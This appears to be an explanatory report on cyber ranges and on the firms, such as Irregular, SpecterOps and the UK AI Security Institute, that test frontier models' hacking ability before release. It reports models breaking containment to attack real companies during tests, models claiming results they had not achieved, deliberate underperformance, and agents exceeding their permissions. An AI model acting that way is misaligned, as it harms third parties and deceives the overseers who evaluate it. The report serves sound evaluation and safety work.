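# Commercial cyber ranges and the firms that test AI models' hacking ability

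## What cyber ranges are and who sells tests of AI hacking

A cyber range is a simulated computer network, cut off from real systems, in which people or software can practise or test attacks and defences. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *cyber range*, defines it as a safe environment for hands-on training, and companies still sell ranges mostly for that purpose. AI developers also use ranges to test, before releasing a new model, whether it could break into a business network with little or no human help. They can do this without harming anyone, as long as the range is properly sealed.

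Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, run some of these tests themselves and bring in outsiders for others. Some outsiders come from the range industry or security consulting, while others, such as the Israeli firm Irregular, specialise in testing AI models.

### What a range contains

A cyber range has the same parts as an ordinary office network. The machines, or hosts, might be laptops, a mail server and a database server. Barriers divide the hosts into network segments, so that a sales department laptop, for example, cannot connect directly to the payroll database. Fictional employees and administrators have accounts with passwords and permissions. Suppliers also try to simulate people using the network. Cloud Range, which sells training exercises, adds simulated email and web traffic to its networks. Irregular's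 *CyScenarioBench* describes simulated employees who vary in how cautiously they respond to deception, and meeting recordings in which a model must find a password.

The network is used to run a scenario, which is a multi-stage task with a fictional setting, a starting position and a fixed objective. The range's operator also needs a way to reset everything, including passwords, files and logs, before the next attempt. Otherwise, one attempt can benefit from changes made in an earlier one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model exploited the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money.

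In a simple example, an AI model has to steal customer records from a fictional insurance firm. It starts with a foothold, meaning control of one office computer, and lists the other hosts that this computer can reach. It finds a technician's password in an old maintenance script and uses it to log in to a backup server in another network segment, a step called lateral movement. Unlike the office computer, the backup server has a connection to the customer database, so the model can copy out the records. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, divides a full attack into seven stages. These include getting into the network and raising one's privileges on a machine already under control, both of which this example skips.

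A capture-the-flag challenge tests one link of such a chain. It is a hacking exercise that a player wins by retrieving hidden text, the flag, from a target system. Finding the technician's password could be one challenge, and breaking into the database another. Neither would test the work in between, such as deciding which hosts deserve attention, keeping track of which password opens which machine, and backing out of a dead end. Irregular argues that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to combine them in sequence.

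Irregular has a commercial reason to say this because it sells scenario tests, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has nothing to sell, found something similar in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. The same model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. That test is a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours.

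The two figures come from different tasks and use different scales. The range result is more informative because it records partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses the data, describes the range as scored by nine milestones on the way to a protected database.

AISI could therefore report that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. A pass-or-fail challenge would have recorded seven failures without showing how close those attempts came to succeeding.

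By December 2026 the strongest models had closed the gap, at least on AISI's ranges. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger controls and no attack path deliberately built in by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 and 11 out of 11.

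Success rates therefore no longer distinguish the two newest models on a range that took five months to build. The models differ only in time and cost, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

### What happens in a test

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. Testers repeat runs because a model's output varies, so it may solve a task once and fail it the next time. A model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. The harness used on The Last Ones was fairly simple. The model reasoned, issued a command, read the result and repeated the cycle, with a standard set of hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

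The choice of harness affects the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, and Booz Allen Hamilton warns that testing a model in isolation understates the risk. A buyer who reads that a model failed a scenario should ask which harness it used.

Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. A model may write that it has copied a database when it has not, so Anthropic advises checking the final state of the environment instead of the model's own account. Transcripts can still reveal events that the score doesn't show. Anthropic learned only by reviewing its transcripts, in July 2026, that its models had attacked real companies during tests.

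### Why developers test before release, and with safeguards off

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company runs cyber tests because a developer has to know what a model can do before deciding how to restrict it. It adds that Anthropic uses outside partners because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone and provide an independent assessment. Test results also feed into formal risk ratings. In mid-November 2026, AISI spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not yet public. OpenAI launched the model later that month with a "Critical" rating for cyber capability under its own thresholds, and AISI said its results supported the rating, as Constantin reports.

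Most such tests run without safeguards, the filters and monitoring that block misuse in the released product. OpenAI explains that AISI tested its models with these filters disabled to measure underlying capability. With the filters on, a failed run would be hard to interpret, because the model might have lacked the skill or a filter might have stopped it halfway. However, a score obtained without safeguards does not describe the product the public gets. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes this warning in its abstract.

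The phrase can also mean more than one thing. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models ran without filters or monitoring but kept their safety training, which can lead a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which also lack that training. A model that still refuses some steps may score below its real ability, so a testing contract should state which version the supplier will get.

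### Who sells these tests

Range vendors mainly sell simulated networks and exercises for human teams. SimSpace, for example, markets its ranges to government agencies, educational institutions and regulated industries that have to document how ready their staff are. Such a vendor knows networks, but a buyer has to check separately whether it also knows how to test a model over hundreds of runs and interpret the transcripts.

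Specialist assessors focus on the model itself. Kovacs's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* describes Irregular's work as testing both a model's potential for misuse by attackers and its resilience to attack. Security consultancies break into clients' networks for a living and can turn that experience into scenarios, as SpecterOps offers to do in *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*. Public institutes such as AISI test models for governments and publish at least some of their findings.

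| Kind of supplier | Example | What it offers | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range vendor | SimSpace | Ranges for training and readiness checks, with reports that follow common security standards | Government agencies, finance, insurance, healthcare, education |
| Range vendor | Cloud Range | Team exercises, if desired on a replica of the customer's own network | Organisations' security teams |
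| Specialist assessor | Irregular | Tests of a model's attacking ability and of its resistance to attack | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK government |
| Consultancy | SpecterOps | Ready-made and custom ranges for AI testing, hosted and managed | AI developers and government evaluators, including AISI |
| Consultancy | Booz Allen Hamilton | A published index that ranks AI models by hacking ability | Readers in US government and industry |
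| Public institute | AISI | Tests of new models, with public reports | The UK government, developers, the public |

Some of the organisations in the table have worked together. SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy and designed ranges for its earlier research. AISI and Irregular collaborated on AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study of how much success rates rise with larger token budgets. This doesn't disqualify either of them, but if a developer asks AISI for a second opinion on Irregular's result, that opinion is worth a little less than one from an organisation that hasn't worked with Irregular.

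Suppliers' descriptions also go out of date quickly. SpecterOps advertises its large ranges by saying that current models struggle with long attack chains. The Zero Energy results, from a range SpecterOps helped build, no longer support this claim.

### From staff training to system cards

The US Department of Defense and other federal agencies began developing cyber ranges in the early 2000s, and a commercial industry grew up around training and exercises. Tests of AI models began separately. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* traces their development from multiple-choice questions about security to challenges borrowed from hacking competitions, and then to more complex tests of specific abilities. Anthropic was still using single challenges in February 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

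Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, a former development manager at Google Research, founded Pattern Labs in 2023. The firm kept a low profile for its first two years, though it was already working for the largest AI developers. On September 17, 2025, it announced its new name, Irregular, and $80 million in funding (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). It had 25 employees, most of them in Israel, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*.

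Irregular's work reaches the public mainly through system cards, in which developers report the tests done on a model they release. OpenAI (2025) published the card for its o3 and o4-mini models on April 16, 2025, and Irregular says it assessed both models' offensive abilities for that card. Irregular says OpenAI then brought it in for GPT-5. The GPT-5.2-Codex card has a separate section on Irregular's evaluations, directly after one on a cyber range. In 2026, the firm tested GPT-6 Astra on three suites of tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic has also worked with Irregular, and named it as an evaluation partner in its July 2026 account of the tests that went wrong.

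### The order of an assessment

A developer that wants an outside test first chooses a supplier, which also determines the kind of test: a rented range, a specialist's private tasks or something built to order. The two sides then agree on payment and secrecy. A model can solve a task from memory if the task was in its training data, so Irregular keeps its scenarios private. Secrecy also leaves outsiders with less to examine.

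Before the first run, someone has to ensure containment, the controls that keep a model under test from reaching anything outside the range. In August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all compromised real systems during Irregular's tests. The scores from the runs mean little until the reader knows how many runs the tester made, which harness it used and which safeguards were off. The last step is to check the result against whatever evidence the developer and the supplier have agreed to release.

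## Renting or commissioning a range from the security-training industry

Anyone who wants to test a model on a realistic network can rent an existing range, pay a vendor for a new one, or build one in-house. A range that works well for training people usually needs changes before it works well for testing a model.

### What the industry sells to human teams

Some vendors, such as the Boston company SimSpace, sell replicas of a customer's production environment, the live systems on which the business runs. *SimSpace expands cyber range to train for AI-led attacks* (Knowles, 2025) reports that customers can connect their own security tools and data feeds to the replica, and that US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, uses the platform. A replica suits defenders because they can rehearse on the network they have to protect. It is less suitable for an AI developer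 who wants to know what a model could do to many kinds of victim, because it shows only one organization's network.

Other vendors sell the same labs and exercises to every customer. Hack The Box, which started in 2017, offers hacking labs and competitions. It claims more than 4 million members and 1,500 business and government customers in a company announcement, *Hack The Box launches the world's first AI cyber range* (Ophie, 2025). Cloud Range's instructors guide teams through simulated breaches, according to the company's *Stay Battle Ready*. Cyberbit and RangeForce compete in the same market. The consultancy SpecterOps also offers capture-the-flag ranges for training security staff, which have had over 4,200 participants by its own count (SpecterOps, 2026).

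Governments buy this kind of training too. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes a four-day exercise at the University of Cincinnati's Ohio Cyber Range Institute, where the Ohio National Guard, state agencies and private companies practised defending against simulated attacks. An exercise like this runs once, with instructors present to restart a broken machine or explain an unclear instruction, whereas a test of an AI model may have to run a hundred times unattended.

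Even ranges for training people are expensive. In *Low-Cost Cyber Exercises with High-Fidelity Realism*, Platt, von Bereghy and colleagues (2026) attribute the cost of both commercial platforms and hand-built labs to dedicated infrastructure, licence fees and weeks of setup. They are presenting a cheaper alternative, so they have some reason to stress the cost.

### What changes when the trainee is an AI agent

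Human trainees usually reach a range through a screen, but a model works through its harness, so the range has to accept commands from a program and return the results as text. If a range can only be used through web pages meant for people, a model's score will partly reflect how well it handles web pages. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent ministry, requires the ranges it buys to work with Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing models.

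Testers also need to run many copies of the same network at once. AISI's April 2026 results for The Last Ones, its simulated corporate attack, come from at least 105 runs by nine models. If each run took ten hours, doing them all on a single copy would take more than six weeks. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. A vendor that can host only one or two copies is therefore of little use for testing before a release.

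Every copy of a range has to start in the same state, and Platt and colleagues note that hand-built labs are hard to reset. Their system creates an entire company network from one file describing the organisation, so a tester can discard a used network and generate a fresh one. SimSpace also automates the creation of its environments.

Automating the design of a range can make its network less coherent. Ghanem (2025), a member of the institute's staff, explains in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that some tools assemble ranges by combining ready-made weaknesses from a list. With such tools, it is hard to produce a network whose parts relate to each other, for example one where a PDF on one machine reveals how a distant part of the network works. A buyer needs automatic rebuilding, but people can still design the network that the software rebuilds.

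Scoring has to run without an instructor. This is easy for a capture-the-flag challenge, since a program only has to compare the model's answer with the hidden text. A range should also record effects, such as whether the stolen data left the network. Ghanem describes two ways to measure partial progress. Testers can define checkpoints in advance, or have an automatic grader read the transcripts and summarise where the model got stuck. He finds the grader useful when there are hundreds or thousands of runs.

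The range needs thorough logs of its own in addition to the transcripts. Ghanem says defenders can learn from these records what an AI attacker looks like from inside a network. For the same reason, he wants ranges to include working security monitoring, so that testers can see whether a model sets off alarms. He would probably check first whether a model can avoid detection, which he says capture-the-flag challenges hardly ever test.

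Models may also have been trained on solutions to hacking challenges, because people who enjoy hacking competitions like to publish how they won and AI developers train models on text from the web. A lab that thousands of customers have completed may have the same problem even if the vendor forbids write-ups. DSIT's contracts require the supplier to hand over its solutions to AISI. They also forbid the supplier from trying the tasks on "any model with logging", probably because the company behind such a model would end up with a copy of the task.

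Keeping tasks private also makes it more expensive to compare a model with people. Public competitions come with free data on how long people needed for each challenge. For a private task, someone has to pay skilled people to attempt it.

Ghanem's broader complaint is that training ranges are too tidy. Many exist to demonstrate one weakness, so they offer few wrong turns. Competition designers also leave out the long work of mapping a network because players find it boring. Evaluators want to see that work, since a model doesn't get bored and might have its biggest advantage over a human attacker there. Ghanem gave the talk in February 2025, before vendors had launched most of their AI products, and he was describing ranges that AISI had examined and found unsuitable. He still considered training ranges a good place to start.

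### What vendors now sell for AI

Several vendors have since launched ranges for AI, with confusingly similar names. Some test whether an AI tool can help defend a company, while others measure how well a model attacks one, which is what a developer needs to know before release. A developer can learn very little about a model's ability to attack from a good result on a defensive test. An AI assistant that sorts security alerts correctly and stays within its permissions, for example, may or may not be able to break into a payroll database.

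SpecterOps sells the second kind. According to its datasheet, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the firm offers dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones, and will host them and run as many copies at once as AI testing requires. Its designers take the attack routes from their work breaking into real clients' networks. Each scenario has at least one route known to succeed, so if a model fails, it isn't because there was no way in.

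SpecterOps also claims that AI developers and government evaluators trust its ranges and that the ranges favour no type of model. AISI is the only government evaluator it names. AISI's thanks in the datasheet and its research on the ranges are good evidence that the firm can build a range that works for testing models. But a buyer can't learn much from them about the ready-made scenarios, which may be quite different from what AISI commissioned.

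Hack The Box announced its AI Range on December 3, 2025. The company intends it for businesses, governments and firms that manage security for others. It says the range contains thousands of targets for attack and defence. Customers can use it to stress-test a model or to compare AI agents with human staff.

Hack The Box's claim that its product is the world's first controlled cyber range for testing AI security agents is hard to accept. CybExer (2025), another range vendor, had announced AI testing inside its range in June 2025. Hack The Box had also won a UK government contract to build ranges for AI agents in December 2024, almost a year before it launched the product.

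Hack The Box's main evidence is a competition it held in April 2025, in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges. They kept pace with 403 human teams on simple problems but fell far behind on the final ones, which required several steps. The contest shows that Hack The Box can put AI agents and people through the same challenges, but it did not test the product, which launched eight months later. Models have also become much better at long attacks since the contest.

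SimSpace's AI Proving Grounds belong to the defensive kind. SimSpace's *How Cyber Ranges Are Evolving Into AI Proving Grounds* argues that companies should move from occasional exercises to constant testing, because an AI agent has to cope with changing conditions. Companies would repeat the same attack many times, compare different models or versions, and collect proof that the agent works reliably. The argument is sensible, and any AI test needs repeated runs on a resettable network. But SimSpace only describes the method and gives no results from an actual agent.

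The company also sells data for training defensive AI, so one vendor can supply both the training material and the test. According to Knowles, its platform can generate large amounts of labelled telemetry, or records of network activity marked to show what each event was.

In June 2026 SimSpace, Corelight, Dropzone AI, SCYTHE and Sondera set up a consortium to promote testing AI defence systems before companies deploy them. TechIntelPro's *Cybersecurity Leaders Launch AI Proving Grounds Consortium* (2026) carries the press release. The launch suggests commercial interest in such tests but is hardly evidence of their quality.

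Cloud Range followed in October 2026 with its AI Validation Range. *Cloud Range launches AI readiness framework for firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a simulated business network with licensed security tools, generated traffic and a library of automated attacks. Companies can have an AI agent act as a security analyst and compare it with human defenders. They can also check whether it exceeds its permissions, which the company's chief executive, Debbie Gordon, presents as the main worry because an agent may reach its goal in a way nobody intended. Cloud Range says organisations already using the range helped shape its method, but the article names none of them and reports no findings.

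As advertised, SimSpace's and Cloud Range's AI products are probably not useful to a frontier developer that wants to measure dangerous abilities, but their underlying networks might be. SimSpace's replicas include simulated users and business software that a purpose-built attack range may lack, and the company could in principle put an attacking model into one. The buyer would still have to do most of the work, which includes adding the tasks, the scoring and probably the link to the harness.

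### The ranges SpecterOps built for the UK AI Security Institute

The best-documented purchase of ranges for AI testing is AISI's. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues wrote its research paper on them, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* attributes to AISI and Irregular in its reference list. SpecterOps has published AISI's thanks for its work on the paper, in which AISI credits the firm with "designing and building the cyber ranges that are foundational to our research".

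The Last Ones is the better known of AISI's first two ranges. To copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, the model has to map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. It also has to do some reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. These tasks depend on each other, so a model that is excellent at exploiting software will still stop partway if it never finds the right password.

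The designers grouped the 32 steps into nine milestones, but the score is the share of steps the model completes, so a run that ends after step 16 scores 0.5. In the runs that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reuses, the models learned only whether they had completed the whole task. A real intruder wouldn't get a signal for partial progress either, and a model that knew it had just passed step 12 could infer that it was on the right track.

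A step count gives every step the same weight, whether it would take an expert ten minutes or three hours. An average can also hide the difference between two groups of runs. Claude Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes three complete attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

AISI acknowledges that the range has no active defenders, has none of the defensive software that companies often install, and does not penalize a model for actions that would trigger an alert. This is a large gap given how much Ghanem had emphasized monitoring a year earlier. Ghanem also said in his talk that AISI's ranges assumed an attacker who already had access to the network. AISI chose this because there are many ways to get in and it was more interested in what a model could do afterwards.

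In its April 2026 report, AISI writes "we built" The Last Ones and doesn't mention SpecterOps, but elsewhere it thanks the firm for both designing and building the range. The two statements are compatible if AISI counts commissioning a range as building it, but someone who read only the report would not know that an outside firm was involved.

DSIT's contract notice *Cyber Range Scenarios for Enterprise Networks* (2025) records an award of £999,600 for realistic company networks in which an AI agent could carry out an attack from start to finish. It lists the supplier as "SpecOpsInc", of Seattle. This is almost certainly SpecterOps, which used the name Specter Ops, Inc. and a Seattle dateline in a press release (SpecterOps, 2017). The notice doesn't name The Last Ones, so the money may have paid for other scenarios as well, or instead.

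Under the contract, the supplier had to deliver:

- a specification for a complex range that works with Inspect, and for the tasks in it
- a solver for each task, meaning a worked solution that proves the task is possible
- an automatic grader that reports how well the model did
- human baselines, and an estimate of the expertise needed to solve each task

The contract explicitly excluded the AI agent, so AISI had to supply the harness. It also ran the models and published the results. According to Ghanem, in early 2025 AISI rented or owned powerful servers and ran a hypervisor on them, a program that lets one physical machine act as many separate ones. It preferred this to containers, the lighter packages that most capture-the-flag challenges use, because containers make it hard to include Windows machines or realistic network monitoring.

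The division of labour affects how much to trust some of the numbers. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. If the contract covered this range, the supplier had to provide the human baselines, so the estimate may rest partly on work by the firm that designed the attack. Designers know the route and can underestimate how long a stranger would take to find it. A buyer should ask who attempted the task, how many of them finished, and whether any had seen the solution.

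### What commissioning costs

Vendors rarely publish prices for custom ranges, but British procurement notices give the value of three contracts for testing AI models' hacking ability. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) bought the first set of tasks from Grey Swan, an AI security company (DSIT, 2024). *Cyber Range Scenarios for Critical National Infrastructure* (DSIT, 2025) records a contract with Hack The Box. The remaining contract, with SpecterOps, has the same list of deliverables as the Hack The Box one.

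| Supplier | What the UK government bought | Value | Contract period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Swan | Private capture-the-flag challenges and an exercise simulating a complete attack, as part of a wider project on misuse | £440,000 | June to October 2024 |
| Hack The Box | Ranges that imitate critical national infrastructure | £590,500 | January to June 2025 |
| SpecterOps (listed as "SpecOpsInc") | Ranges that imitate company networks | £999,600 | March to April 2025 |

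The three contracts total just over £2 million. Their scopes differ too much to compare their value, and none of the notices includes the number of scenarios the government received. A buyer who wants custom ranges with solutions, grading and human baselines can expect to pay roughly £500,000 to £1 million, plus its own costs for servers, staff and model usage.

These ranges also become outdated quickly. The SpecterOps contract was due to end in April 2025, and a model completed The Last Ones for the first time about a year later. AISI reports that a newer version of the same model solved its other early range, Cooling Tower, soon afterwards. If a range costs a million pounds and can distinguish between the best models for only a year or so, it makes more sense to treat its price as a yearly expense than as an investment. AISI has already had to replace its first ranges with harder ones,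 developed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's public authority on cyber defence, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

### Whether to rent, commission or build

Renting is the quickest option. A vendor like SpecterOps hosts ready-made scenarios, so a team without range engineers can start testing soon after signing. Renting is a reasonable way to try out a harness, compare two versions of a model, or find out whether a model is near the level that would justify a more expensive test.

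The weakness of a rented scenario is that other customers use it too. Their models may have produced transcripts that ended up in training data, and people may have practised on a similar network in a training course. SpecterOps describes its scenarios as the "greatest hits" of its engagements, and it also trains security staff on real attack paths. A buyer should ask which groups of people and which models have attempted a scenario. Without this history, the buyer can't rule out that a high score came from memory. A low score is easier to interpret, provided the vendor can show that its solver still works on the current version.

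Commissioning makes more sense when the result will influence a decision about release. The buyer can choose the type of victim, decide whether the network has active defences, and keep the solution private. Ghanem says AISI commissioned its first custom challenges before it adapted public ones because it understood the risks it cared about better than the organisers of a hacking competition did. But commissioning is expensive and slow. DSIT awarded the SpecterOps contract in January 2025 and work began in March, which is too long a wait for a developer whose model is due out in six weeks.

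Building a range in-house gives the most control over secrecy and changes, but few organisations have the network engineers, Windows administrators, monitoring specialists and experienced attackers it requires. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare because people with these skills are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably the right use of their time. A frontier developer can afford to hire some of them, but it would then be testing its own models, so it would still need an outsider to make the result credible.

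These options can be combined effectively. AISI paid outside specialists for networks and scenarios, but planned to run its ranges on its own servers with its own testing software. This is probably the best arrangement for a large developer, as long as the contract includes the files needed to rebuild and modify the range. The developer's staff can then add defences or close an easy route once models start to succeed, without paying for a new network. A smaller company that tests a model once or twice a year would get little use out of those files. It would do better to rent a scenario and spend the money saved on extra runs and on someone to read the transcripts.

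## How a specialist firm assesses a model before release

A developer that rents a range still has to run the tests and interpret the results. A specialist assessor does both and brings its own private tasks. Irregular's methods are the easiest to describe because it has published a good deal about them. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* outlines the usual routine, and its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers one job for OpenAI, from June 2026.

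### From access to summary

The developer first gives the firm access to an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), its outside testers receive early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during development, and some of OpenAI's own test results. Where necessary, OpenAI agrees not to retain data from the tests. Irregular has good reason to ask for this, because its tasks lose their value if they leak into training data.

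OpenAI's cybersecurity testers test the model with and without its safety mitigations. Several other organisations have read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. Without that access, a cyber tester would find it harder to tell whether a model is weak or deliberately underperforming.

The two sides then have to agree on the settings, such as the model version, the harness, the token budget and any internet access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they left out the cyber safeguards OpenAI uses in the released product. Irregular also varies the settings between experiments to cover different kinds of attacker.

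This step seems to have been too informal. Martin reports that Anthropic said a "misunderstanding" with Irregular had left test machines open to the internet while the models were told they had no internet access. Irregular has since promised a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with the customer. A buyer should insist on a written list of settings before the first run, whichever firm it hires.

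Irregular puts at least one other model through the same tests as a baseline. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was its predecessor, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products, but GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe ones, so Irregular concluded that the new model was only slightly stronger. This comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 was itself safe. If OpenAI had underestimated GPT-5.5's abilities, relying on the comparison would lead it to underestimate GPT-5.6 Sol's too.

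A typical job takes thousands of runs or more across all the models. Software can check whether a run reached its objective, but people have to work out why a run failed. When Irregular tested GPT-5, for example, it found runs in which the model identified the right approach and then dropped it, sometimes because it judged the approach unlikely to work. A success rate would count these runs as ordinary failures, even though a slightly more persistent model might have succeeded.

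At the end, the firm summarises its findings for the developer. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card covers the assessment in about four pages, and Irregular published its own short account. Irregular's public report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes three of the vulnerabilities only in general terms, because some may still be present in products that people use.

The developer, not the firm, turns these findings into a risk rating. In July 2026, Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concluded that Meta's new model did not materially change the cyber threat landscape. On the same day, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out a "high" cyber risk before it applied safeguards. Meta also had other evidence, and its threshold is whether a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

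### What a turnaround of two or three days rules out

Irregular says its typical turnaround is about 48 to 72 hours. It doesn't say when that period begins or whether it includes the final analysis. AISI had four days for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Nobody can read every transcript in that time. If a job has 3,000 runs and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, reading them all takes 500 hours, or seven people working around the clock for three days, at a firm that had 25 employees in 2025. Ten minutes is optimistic, because a long run can have hundreds of turns. Reviewers therefore have to rely on software to choose what they read, and they are likely to miss rare events such as the containment failures of 2026, which Irregular says occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

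Automatic filters are less helpful here than in ordinary security work. A tool that looks for suspicious activity will flag nearly everything, since the model is supposed to be attacking something. Irregular says the filter has to account for what each test allows, and that the industry's current tools don't do this well enough.

The deadline also leaves little time to repeat a long test. GPT-6 Astra's median time on AISI's Zero Energy range was 42.6 hours. A firm could start many such runs at once, but if it discovered a faulty setting at the end, it would have no time to fix it and start again.

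Finding the best harness for a new model takes trial and error too, and a firm that reuses its harness from the previous model may underestimate the new one. The firm can also only use tasks that already exist, so if the developer notices an unexpected ability a week before release, nobody will have time to build a good scenario to test it.

A quick assessment can therefore show whether a new model is much better than the last one at a known set of tasks. It is much weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve with the model over several months. Developers could reduce this problem by giving the firm earlier checkpoints to practise on, as OpenAI says it does, and using the last three days to confirm the results on the final version.

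### Atomic Challenges

Irregular used three suites of tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol. The simplest is Atomic Challenges, also called Atomic Tasks, in which each task has a single objective. The suite has three parts:

- Network attack tasks place the model among simulated devices, where it has to explore its surroundings and plan its actions.
- Vulnerability research and exploitation tasks ask it to find a weakness in software and make use of it.
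- Evasion tasks ask it to do something without setting off security tools.

For each task, Irregular gives the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools, then allows it a limited number of interactions. The run succeeds if the flag appears in the model's commands, the results of those commands or the model's own text. The firm wrote most of the tasks itself. They range from trivial checks that a model can follow instructions to problems meant to challenge top specialists.

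Tasks like these are good at isolating a skill. In the vulnerability tasks, Irregular removes alternative solutions, such as logging in with a stolen password, so that a model can succeed only by finding the weakness. But real attackers have to decide which approach to take, and these tasks don't test that decision. A model could be excellent at breaking software and still waste days on it when a password was available.

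The suite's tasks, at least up to the hard level, have become too easy to separate the best models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once. The suite's contents also vary. Less than two weeks after Irregular published the GPT-5.6 Sol results, Meta reported results on 40 tasks, 25 of them medium or hard. Either the suite changed or the two developers received different selections, so a buyer needs the exact task list to compare its model with a competitor's.

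### CyScenarioBench

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can combine such skills into a complete attack. The test used 11 scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol and ten for Meta's model. Meta says the scenarios cover areas including supply chains, cloud systems, Windows machines and industrial equipment.

Each scenario is based on an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to an objective and what an attacker needs before each step. Irregular uses the tree to see where a model chose a bad branch, lost track of the network's state or kept pursuing a dead end. The simulated networks also contain monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. In this respect CyScenarioBench is more demanding than AISI's early ranges, which had no active defenders, though Irregular doesn't say how many scenarios include these tools.

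Partial progress can reveal improvement that a count of completed scenarios would mostly miss. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 completed only one of the ten scenarios, in one of 20 attempts, but it gained a foothold in six and got as far as moving through the network in four. Its predecessor had never got past the foothold.

Irregular also presents the suite as a way to measure how much a model helps an unskilled attacker. The published results don't measure this, because the models worked on their own. A novice might improve on the model's results by telling it to stop repeating a failed step, or worsen them by giving it bad instructions. Measuring how much the model helps would require a study comparing people who use it with people who don't.

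The firm also acknowledges that its simulated companies are less complex than real ones, that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse, and that the suite doesn't fully cover attacks by several cooperating models. The last gap matters more as developers release models that work in teams.

### FrontierCyber

FrontierCyber is the newest and hardest suite. The model attacks real products, such as phones, routers and databases, that Irregular hosts for the test. These products contain no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* defines each challenge by the system under attack, the security objective, and a configuration that fixes the model's starting position, tools and budget. The model chooses how to attack. As in the simpler tasks, a hidden flag confirms success.

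Breaking into a product that people actually use is strong evidence of a model's hacking ability, and the model can't have memorised the solution if nobody knew of one. But a failure is hard to interpret. SpecterOps can promise that each of its scenarios has at least one working route, whereas a phone with the latest updates may have no weakness that any attacker could find in the time allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, and no one knows how many of the other 178 could be solved.

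Before a test, Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language, the strength of the defences and how closely other researchers have examined the product. It then compares these estimates with the results across the suite. The firm also places markers that reveal partial progress. On a phone, for instance, it installs an app with a distinctive name that a web browser has no legitimate way to learn. If a model working through the browser mentions the name, it has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the objective. Experts review such cases with help from an AI grader, which the firm calibrates against their judgments.

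Some challenges use older versions of software with known flaws to test whether a model can turn a published weakness into a working attack. This is useful to know, but exploiting a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one. Irregular marks these challenges separately, and a summary of the results should do the same.

Real products also change from day to day. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol found a bug fix that a product's developers had added to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. It inferred that the installed version still had the bug and completed the challenge about four hours into the run. A model tested an hour earlier wouldn't have had this clue. Irregular therefore says developers should compare models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. This makes FrontierCyber a poor tool for tracking progress over a year, unless the firm retests older models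 alongside each new one.

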